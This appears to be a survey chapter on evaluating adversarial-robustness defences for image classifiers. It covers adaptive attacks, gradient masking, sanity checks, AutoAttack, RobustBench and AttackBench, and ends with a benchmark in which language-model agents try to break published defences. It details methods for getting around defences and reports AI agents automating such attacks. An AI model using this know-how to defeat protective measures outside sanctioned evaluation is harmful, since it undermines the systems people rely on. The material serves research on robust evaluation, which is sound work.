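A claim of 60% robust accuracy covers every attack the threat model allows, including ones nobody has invented yet. One attack that lowers accuracy to 40% is enough to refute it. Attacks that fail to push accuracy below 60% support the claim but can't prove it, even if there are a thousand of them, and they add little support if they all fail for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that something can't be done.

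Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can point out a mistake in a proof without having to show that the theorem is false, but critics of a defence usually have to build an attack that works. Zimmermann and colleagues think people should instead assume that a new defence fails until its evaluation gives them good reason to believe otherwise. The amount of work that re-testing takes supports this view, since many defences would otherwise be accepted only because nobody had tried to break them. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as they did attacking them, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues put the ratio at one paper re-testing old defences for every ten proposing new ones.

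Critics must also test a defense within the limits its designers claim. If designers claim robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute their claim. The first critique of "Ensemble everything everywhere" accidentally used changes larger than the defense's claimed limit.

### Before the attack starts

Besides making the claim testable, a precise threat model keeps designers from assuming that the attacker will give up early. Hardly any real attacker could compute 100 steps of PGD but not 1,000, so Carlini and colleagues treat the number of steps as part of the test, not the threat model. Kerckhoffs' principle lets designers keep a small secret from the attacker, but only if nobody can work it out by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each input meet this condition, but a fixed random vector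 added to the model's outputs does not, because an attacker can compare the outputs with the expected ones and subtract the difference.

The evaluation then needs adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Researchers tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so an attack may fail against a new defence only because that defence is different. Designers should ask why their defence might stop a standard attack from working properly, and then build an attack without that problem. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know the defence is there. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors, to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit and asked others not to cite the study to justify such tests.

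Released code matters because a program can contain errors that don't appear in the paper's description. Carlini broke one version of SABRE by omitting one line of its code during the attack, which someone with only the paper could not have done. Under the guidance, designers should also release the trained model they tested and a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an input.

### Results that cannot be right

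Readers can catch many faulty evaluations by comparing the published figures, without running any experiments. Most of these sanity checks rely on the principle that if one attacker can do everything a second attacker can, the first should do at least as well. If the first does worse in the published figures, somebody ran that attack badly.

| What should happen | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Many small steps beat one large step | The attack can correct its direction as it goes |
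| A larger budget never raises accuracy | It permits every change that the smaller budget permitted |
| With an unlimited budget, accuracy falls to zero | The attacker can replace the picture with one from another class |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack |
| Random changes find nothing that the real attack missed | The attack is supposed to search better than chance |
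| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | Otherwise the search had not finished |
| The attack succeeds once the defence is removed | Otherwise it may not work on any model |

Designers sometimes run a check and misread it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that classifies a picture by combining several networks' answers to different yes-or-no questions about it. The defence's designers plotted accuracy against the attacker's budget and took the falling curve as crucial evidence that they were not masking gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn any picture solid grey, so a working attack should have reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

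The defense's code applied a logarithm, an exponential and another logarithm in succession, and rounding errors ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and changed the loss, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20% for perturbations of up to about 8/255. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, repeated each search from five starting points, and counted an attack as successful if any step of the search fooled the model. This reduced accuracy to under 5%, compared with the 57% the designers had reported.

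Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. The comparison with black-box attacks is of little use for randomised defences, because randomness defeats most black-box attacks too. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could probably pass every check on their list, and that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest then known, fails at least one.

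### Counting what several attacks break

Suppose a test set has 100 pictures, and the model labels all of them correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks 40 of them and attack B breaks 35. An evaluator who reports only the stronger attack will give a robust accuracy of 60%. But an attacker can try both on every picture and use whichever works. If both attacks work on 20 of the pictures, together they break 40 + 35 − 20 = 55, so robust accuracy is at most 45%.

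The correct count takes the worst result for each picture first and averages afterwards. If a(x) is the altered picture that attack a makes from x,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right]\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right]$$

The two totals alone don't determine the left-hand side. In the example it could be anything from 25%, if A and B broke no pictures in common, to 60%, if B broke only pictures that A also broke. Carlini and colleagues note that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often close to the combined figure, but evaluators can't know whether it is until they count picture by picture. The count is also a sanity check. If A used the model's weights and B did not, the 15 pictures that only B broke would suggest that the defence was masking gradients.

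Randomised defences make it harder to count successful attacks. Tramèr and colleagues examined one classifier that mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, depending on its random choices. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 14 times has about an even chance of seeing an error. Whether that error counts as a successful attack depends on whether the threat model allows repeated attempts.

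### Thirteen evaluations that were not enough

By 2020 most designers had accepted the advice about adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent machine learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and got around all of them with known techniques. By their account, all but three of the original papers (the sparse Fourier transform, the new training loss and EMPIR) had tried adaptive attacks. The designers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results. Because Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences for variety, their result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, but they fixed the list before they knew the results and reported every case.

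The table sorts the defences by the main fault in the original test, although several had more than one. Accuracies are for CIFAR-10.

| Fault | Defence | Result of the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left a step out of the attack | Sparse Fourier transform, which compresses pictures of digits | Needs to change 15 pixels, the same as with no defence; designers claimed over 75% accuracy at 55 |
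| Mishandled randomness | Mixup inference, which blends the picture with others | Accuracy from 57% to 44%, against 42.5% without the defence |
| | ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and fills them in | 35% to 15% |
| Pursued the wrong objective | The Odds are Odd, a detector | Detection from 71% to 0% |
| | Generative classifiers, which test how well each class explains the picture | Every attack succeeds |
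| | A new training loss | 24% to under 0.5% |
| | Asymmetrical adversarial training, with one detector per class | 30% to 11%, and 55% to 37% for a second version |
| | Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a two-part detector | 0%, with no attack detected |
| Searched too briefly, or with bad gradients | k-Winners Take All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50% to 0.2%, with adversarial training |
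| | Error-correcting codes | 57% to under 5% |
| | Ensemble diversity | 48% to 0% |
| | EMPIR, a vote among networks with coarsely rounded weights | 1.5%, at a third of the budget where designers reported 13.5% |
| | Temporal dependency, a detector for altered speech | Every attack succeeds, with a change 12% larger than without the defence |

Mixup Inference ran several attacks that each ignored part of the randomness, then averaged the finished images, but averaging failed attacks usually produces another failed attack. Averaging the gradient at every step, as EOT does, gives the attack a usable direction. ME-Net restarted its attack many times, which doesn't help if every restart follows an unreliable gradient.

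An attack with the wrong objective can fail even if its search is perfect, and this flaw is harder to spot. In asymmetrical adversarial training, a classifier assigns the picture a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the picture. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. Only the detector for the class the classifier had chosen mattered, so the attack was partly optimizing a score that might have no effect. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if raising it always brings the attack closer to success, and they found inconsistent losses in several of the thirteen papers.

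### A detector that listens for noise

The Odds are Odd, by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, assumes that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than it disturbs ordinary pictures. A classifier gives each class a score z and chooses the highest. For a picture x with the label y, the detector takes the lead of y over another class i and measures how much of it disappears, on average, when it adds noise δ:

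$$\text{drop}=\big(z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

If the drop is above a threshold for any other class, the detector rejects the picture.

Suppose that noise cuts an ordinary picture's lead from 8 to 7, and that a drop of more than 3 is treated as a sign of an attack. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it might give the wrong label a lead of 30, which noise cuts to 12. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops as soon as the label changes, perhaps with a lead of 0.1, which noise turns into −5. The drops of 18 and 5.1 are both above the threshold, so both attacks are detected.

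The designers also tried PGD with the gradient averaged over the noise. This makes the wrong label more likely to persist under noise, but it doesn't correct the abnormally large lead. If noise now reduces that lead only from 30 to 20, the detector still measures a drop of 10.

Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture x_t from another class and looked for a permitted change that would give the attacked picture x′ the same scores, by minimising

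$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

In the example, the wrong label would end up with a lead of about 8, like an ordinary picture's. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples. A version with ten sources of noise, which needed more computation, caught only 10%, because its designers had to make each test less sensitive to keep false alarms down. When the critics averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none. The designers had also averaged over the noise, but they had used the wrong objective.

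### An ensemble and ten steps of PGD

Ensemble diversity trains several networks together and rewards them for making different predictions about the wrong classes, so that a single change to an input is less likely to fool them all. Its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a small budget of 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

Nothing in the method seemed likely to mask gradients, but two of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble beat a leading adversarially trained network by 30.4% to 27.8%. PGD also did worse than a nearly identical attack that starts from the original picture instead of a random point nearby. The designers had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so PGD could move each pixel value by at most the budget. A value that started at the lower edge of its range could only get back to the middle, so the random start,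 which should have helped PGD, used up steps.

Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. More steps made no further difference, so the search would have passed the doubling check, but running it three times on each picture lowered accuracy to 7%.

They then switched to an attack that works in the opposite direction, starting from a badly distorted picture that the model already gets wrong and moving towards the original along the border between right and wrong answers. This reduced the model's accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to 0%. The designers had also tried several attacks, but three were closely related to PGD and tended to fail on the same pictures.

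### When can the attacker stop?

Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping attacks as simple as possible. They start with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and add a complication only when they know what it is for, because a failed simple attack is much easier to diagnose. Complicated defences often depend on one part. The generative classifiers combined four terms into each class's score, but only one varied much between classes, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked that one.

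They also ask designers not to copy these attacks as templates. For any given attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it but is not robust. An attack that broke an earlier defence is a useful first test of a new one, but surviving it proves little. The attacks used in adversarial training shouldn't be copied unchanged either. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone keeps over 40% on the same kind of network, probably because the attack used in training was too weak against ME-Net.

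There is no rule for when to stop attacking a defence, but the critics explain why they trusted their figures for asymmetrical adversarial training. One version kept 11% accuracy under attack and the other 37%, both lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. The defence and the attacks were simple, and the defence had no obvious way to mask gradients. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. The critics also cited the defence's interpretable gradients, but that reason now looks weaker because "Ensemble everything everywhere" had interpretable gradients and almost no robustness.

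### Planting examples for the attack to find

To find out whether an attack is too weak, Zimmermann and colleagues run it on a model that they know has an adversarial example to find:

1. Take one test picture and draw 999 random altered versions from inside the permitted range, plus one from a corner of it, where every pixel value has changed by the full budget.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to answer "inside" for the original and the 999 versions, and "corner" for the other one. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
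3. Run the designers' own attack on the new model, starting from the original picture. The corner version is an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound attack should find it or another like it.
4. Try random search as well. If that also succeeds, the test was too easy to mean anything.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures. Detectors need a second, inverted test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first test by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

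Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defences, several of which appear in the table above. The original attacks failed it in eleven cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the test led to the first breaks of the other two. For one of these two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the designers' attack found only 4% of the planted examples because part of the network was updating itself during the attack. Freezing that part and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 let the attack find every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%. The other defence included a detector, but its designers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both parts cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

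The score estimates s from the third section, the chance that an attack finds an error if one exists. Someone who was 90% sure that a defence had adversarial examples should still be 89.6% sure after an attack with s = 0.04 has failed. The estimate is rough because the planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but 4% is low enough that the attack's failure is still weak evidence of robustness.

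The test missed two bad evaluations. In the first, EMPIR's designers had set their attack to move images away from the model's predicted label rather than the true one, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not expose this because the modified model makes no mistakes before the attack. In the second, random search found more than 75% of the planted examples, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

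Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken their defences. A weak attack that succeeds still refutes the robustness claim, and its low test score only suggests that a better attack would do more damage. Because all thirteen defences had flawed evaluations, the study measures how often the test catches a flawed evaluation but provides much less evidence of how often it would reject a sound one.

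### Watching the search for signs of failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, watch the attack while it runs on the real defence. They list six ways in which a gradient attack can fail, with a measurable sign for each:

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation returns an error | BPDA |
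| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| The program throws away a success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the last one does not | Return the best step |
| The search stops early | The last ten steps made at least 1% of the total progress | More steps, or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The example fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack everything |
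| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The third failure was new, and it affected the versions of PGD in four widely used software libraries. In a test of k-Winners Take All, the attack found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the pictures.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attacks on seven defences whose evaluations were known to be wrong, and measured accuracies from 32% to 95%. At least one sign appeared in every case, and the matching remedies reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9%. For ensemble diversity, the fourth sign appeared on every picture, and raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 was enough to cut accuracy from 48% to 0%. The 9% was for k-Winners Take All, where two signs remained after the remedies. Those signs correctly indicated that the attack was still too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues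 had already reduced the accuracy of such networks to less than 0.2% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points instead of 2,000.

No warning sign appeared for an undefended network, whose accuracy fell to 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. But when Pintor and colleagues tested six other published models, the attack got stuck on some pictures for every model, even with an unlimited budget. They called all six evaluations unreliable, which is fair because an attack should never fail under those conditions, but the models aren't necessarily weak. An evaluation is flagged if the attack has trouble with even one picture in ten. Most of the six models also use forms of adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on altered pictures and chatbots, still describe as holding up against adaptive attacks. To find out how much lower the figures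 should be, someone would have to design a better loss for each model, and Pintor and colleagues say this remedy is the hard one to automate.

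## Can evaluation be standardised or automated?

Most of the sound evaluations described so far depended on someone studying one defence and building an attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate this work, because an adaptive attack always needs tuning to its target. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested how far a fixed procedure could get. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the published advice could evaluate a defence badly, and they blamed the lack of a test that worked without adjustment. They built AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on any image classifier.

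### Four attacks with nothing to tune

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust, as it did for ensemble diversity. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget to explore the permitted range, then shortens them to refine what it has found. It checks its progress eight times in a run of 100 steps, more often towards the end. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best picture it has found.

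The two versions try to raise different losses. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but a designer can accidentally block this version by scaling up the network's scores. Suppose a network gives the right class a score of 10 and the other two classes scores of 6 and 2. Converted to probabilities, these scores give the right class about 98%. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, every picture keeps its label, but the probability of the class that scored 6 falls to about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then also zero, and PGD stops moving.

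Croce and Hein designed a loss for the second version that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

$$L = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the right class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. It rises to zero when another class scores as high as the right one. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

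Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than adapting the step size did. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the new loss. Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, lowered these figures to 54.0% and 48.5%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the most damaging change within the budget. It treats the border between the right class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards it. FAB needs gradients too, but of the class scores instead of the loss, so it can work on some models where the gradient of the loss is useless.

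Square Attack, the last of the four, needs no gradients. It makes random changes to an image, checks the model's output scores and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a wrong answer, using at most 5,000 queries per image. It is usually weaker than the other three, but gradient masking does not stop it.

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Among the 49 models that always give the same answer to the same picture, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their designers had claimed. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The other model's robust accuracy was 0.03 points higher than claimed, and its designers had tested it with an attack that needed much more computation and used 180 restarts. Croce and Hein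 also ran nine tests on six randomised models, some of them at two budgets. Robust accuracy was lower than claimed in every test, and by more than 10 points in seven.

Some of these comparisons are rough because a few papers had used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models from the designers' code. Neither problem plausibly explains a gap of 30 points. Nobody had adapted AutoAttack to any of these defences, so the designers could have caught the inflated claims without special insight into their own methods.

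Four of the CIFAR-10 results show why the mixture of attacks matters. The table gives the accuracy under each attack for Mądry and colleagues' public network, Atzmon and colleagues' model, Kim and Wang's model, and k-Winners Take All, which Tramèr and colleagues broke in the same year.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
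| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Kim and Wang | 91.5% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 35.4% | 61.3% | 34.2% | 57.2% |
| k-Winners Take All | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

Attacks using the cross-entropy loss barely reduced the accuracy of the Atzmon model, whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. Ordinary PGD became effective after Croce and Hein divided the model's output scores by a large constant. Against k-Winners Take All, FAB failed on every image, and random search was the most effective attack. On the Mądry network, the three gradient attacks gave accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, and all of them beat random search, as expected when the gradients are reliable.

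### Which models may enter the leaderboard?

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack. They run the test themselves instead of accepting a designer's figures, and they ask for a public paper that describes the method and a copy of the trained model. An entry also has to satisfy three technical rules:

| Rule | Reason | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model must have usable gradients | Gradient attacks learn nothing from a slope of zero, attacks without gradients are weaker, and BPDA needs a different stand-in for each defence | Rounding, thermometer encoding |
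| The same picture must always get the same answer | Randomness makes gradients noisy, EOT does not always correct for it, and robust accuracy itself becomes ambiguous | Random resizing, random ensembles |
| The model may not run an optimisation loop when it classifies a picture | Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or very expensive | Defense-GAN, models that adjust themselves to each input |

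The rules closely match the three forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. They are easy to justify because most defences of these kinds had turned out to hinder the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues add that they know of no competitive defence that relies only on zero gradients.

But the rules exclude methods for being hard to test, and such methods can still work. The ban on randomness covers randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. Smoothing is one of the main ways to get a mathematical certificate of robustness, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can be useful for this. Detectors don't fit naturally on the leaderboard either, because a model has to assign every picture to a class and cannot reject any. Croce and colleagues admit that the restrictions may bias the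 leaderboard, but they prefer trustworthy scores to open entry. They promise to lift the restrictions when someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded methods.

The leaderboard only scores networks that run as one fixed, differentiable calculation, which leaves designers little to vary except the training. The best entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, with additions such as extra data or averaged weights. This is partly because adversarial training held up better than most of the alternatives, which earlier critics had broken by hand, and partly because of the entry rules. We can't tell from the leaderboard alone how much each reason contributed.

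The ranking is also based on one number at one budget. Some entries have other aims, such as a smaller network, training that takes less compute, or a margin of safety that varies from image to image. RobustBench mentions these aims in notes under the paper's title, but they don't raise an entry's position. A designer whose method works best at half the standard budget, or against a different kind of change, therefore has a reason to work on something else.

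A fixed test also invites tuning, even by honest researchers. Suppose that a designer tries 50 variants of a method, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%. Suppose also that AutoAttack overstates each one by a slightly different amount, 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The designer keeps the variant with the highest score. The largest of 50 normally distributed values is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will score around

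$$50 + 2 + 2.25 \times 1.5 \approx 55.4\%.$$

The paper will then report a gain of more than three points over the typical variant, although all 50 are equally robust. Choosing variants by their AutoAttack scores selects both for robustness and for weaknesses that AutoAttack misses.

### Where AutoAttack goes wrong

Croce and colleagues found one of those blind spots themselves. The 18.5% accuracy they measured for k-Winners Take All looked suspicious because Square Attack had lowered it by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Square Attack doesn't use the network's weights, so it shouldn't succeed where attacks that use them fail. Running it from 30 random starts instead of one cut the accuracy to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of such networks to below 0.2% with an attack designed for them.

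AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and the RobustBench leaderboard marks the entry as possibly unreliable. RobustBench also invites outsiders to attack the listed models and shows the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved. The leaderboard is therefore not fully automatic, because people can correct the initial figure from the standard test.

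Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) describe a more serious failure in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They froze an ordinary classifier's weights and put a small noise-removing network in front of it. They trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with extremely small weight updates. The front end barely changed the images, so it could hardly have made the classifier more robust. Yet one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under ordinary PGD rose from 0% without the front end to 88% with it.

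A function's output can stay very close to its input while its slope is misleading. For example, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. An attacker who follows that slope will often move in the wrong direction. Something similar may have happened in the front end, although it contained none of the components that usually mask gradients. It was differentiable throughout and had a direct connection from input to output, which designers normally add to keep gradients useful.

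Square Attack still reduced that first model's accuracy to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have exposed its weakness. The results were worse when the classifier behind the front end had received light adversarial training. Boytsov and colleagues tested these models on 500 images, along with an ensemble that picks one of three such models at random for each calculation.

| Defence | No attack | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Attack that bypasses the front end |
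| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice among three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The attack in the last column is simple. The front end leaves pictures almost unchanged, so the attacker can ignore it, build adversarial examples on the bare classifier and submit them to the complete model.

RobustBench has some protection against both defences. The single model seems to satisfy all three rules, but its drop from 92.4% to 41.0% under Square Attack would trigger the warning. The random ensemble breaks the second rule, so it would be ineligible for the leaderboard. But researchers also use AutoAttack outside RobustBench, where nobody enforces the rules. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it recommends its version for randomised defences in a message that Boytsov and colleagues consider easy to miss. That version omits Square Attack,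 so it lacks the comparison that would have revealed the masking. "Ensemble everything everywhere" relied on the same version.

AutoAttack failed when masked gradients disabled its first three attacks and randomness disabled the fourth. Randomness alone was not enough to make it fail. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different kinds of network without front ends. Ordinary PGD left these ensembles with about 65% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to between 29% and 47%, slightly below their members' average when tested separately.

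The checks in the previous section would have caught this, because the accuracy of the models with front ends did not fall to zero even when the attacker could change every pixel value by the full brightness range. A single AutoAttack score at 8/255 does not reveal the problem, but running the standard attack at several budgets would, with little extra effort.

AutoAttack is more trustworthy on networks trained with plain adversarial training, where different attacks tend to give similar results. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack on record in 2021 beat the second best by only 0.03 points. We should discount this agreement a little, because researchers had been testing new attacks on that network for years, and Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have become specialised to it.

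### The same attack in different software

A standard test also has to use the same code everywhere. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public software libraries and from the inventors' own code. It ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with default settings and a limit of 2,000 passes through the model per image.

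They scored each attack over a range of budgets. As the budget grows, accuracy falls, and a better attack makes it fall sooner, so the area under the curve is smaller. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the best attacks together reduce accuracy to zero. If A is the area for one attack and A* the area when the best result for every picture counts, then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

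An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the best result on every picture scores 1. For a model with 90% clean accuracy and ε₀ = 0.1, the rectangle ρε₀ has an area of 0.09. If A* is 0.03 and an attack leaves an area of 0.045, it scores (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03) = 0.75.

On CIFAR-10, the original implementation of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The implementation in ART, a widely used library, scored 26%. The main difference Cinà and colleagues found in the code was that ART used five random starts and the original used one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the attack could try smaller budgets.

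This gap partly reflects the limit on passes, since extra starts should help an evaluator without one. The gap was also smaller in the ℓ∞ norm, where ART's version scored 77.5% and the original 97.5%. Still, someone who used the default settings under the same limit would have run a much weaker test and seen no error message.

The original code for an attack was not always the best choice. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy by default, and AdvLib used the scale-invariant loss. Cinà and colleagues also found programs that crashed, for example when an image in a batch belonged to the last class. Crashes are easier to notice than a poor default setting, which produces a believable number.

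No single attack scored 100%, which supports AutoAttack's strategy of combining several. But the scores only compare attacks with each other, so a program can score 100% despite missing an adversarial example if the other 101 miss it too.

These differences matter for regulation as well as research. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short follow-up that cites the AI Act's robustness requirements, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that a certificate based on a flawed attack may be invalid. If a European standard required providers to test with Auto-PGD but didn't specify the program and its settings, two laboratories could reach very different conclusions about the same model. RobustBench avoids this problem by running the same version of one test on every entry, which is a strong argument for standardisation even if the test misses some weaknesses.

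### Can AI agents do the adapting?

Tramèr and colleagues were right about fixed programs, as k-Winners Take All and the front end show. An AI agent differs from a fixed program because it can read a defence's code, try an attack, look at the result and change its approach. Carlini had already used GPT-4 to write the code that broke AI-Guardian, but he devised the attacks himself.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can carry out the whole evaluation. According to the paper's first version, from March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) looked for defences in 612,495 arXiv papers. A simple text classifier narrowed these down to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 possible defences. The researchers then chose 211 by hand that had public code and differed enough from each other. After a few hours' work on each, they got only 46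 to run. Most of the others needed outdated software or lacked instructions.

Some papers had several implementations, so the 46 papers gave 51 defences to attack. The researchers added 24 exercises from a Google course on evaluating robustness, which contains published defences rewritten to be short and clear. For each defence, the agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions of them. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

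General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that works through four sub-tasks in order, as a human attacker would. The table shows how many of the 51 real-world defences each of three models got through at each stage.

| Sub-task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the defence on a picture and get class probabilities | 31 | 15 | 18 |
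| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Attack with one step of FGSM | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Attack with many steps of PGD | 11 | 6 | 3 |

Half of the best model's 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the old first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. Better coding agents should be able to overcome these programming failures.

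The failures at later stages are more relevant to the 2020 claim. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents could compute and follow a gradient, but they never correctly identified a way around the masking. In one case, the agent wrote its own gradient for a step that had none, but it just returned the sum of the pixel values. An adaptive attack requires the insight to choose a good substitute for such a step. Giving the agent the defence's paper did not help, and even a published attack on the defence made little difference.

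The final version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, reports higher scores:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models perform almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real-world defences. A test on tidy code would not have shown most of this difference. The real-world defences seem to be harder mostly because of the state of their code, since the exercises come from the same research literature.

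The 37% somewhat understates the agents' success on breakable defences, because the benchmark also includes a few defences based on adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, keeps 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, just above half its clean accuracy of 87.1%, so it would not count as broken. Carlini and colleagues also caution that some of their versions of the defences may be simplified or have poor settings, so breaking one does not prove that the original method fails.

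The scores probably understate what agents can do now, since Opus 4 came out in May 2025. They already weaken the strong form of the 2020 view, because agents broke more than a third of a varied set of real-world defences without a person tuning each attack. But the published results don't yet show an agent that can regularly diagnose why a new defence resists attack, the task that took Tramèr and colleagues most of their effort.

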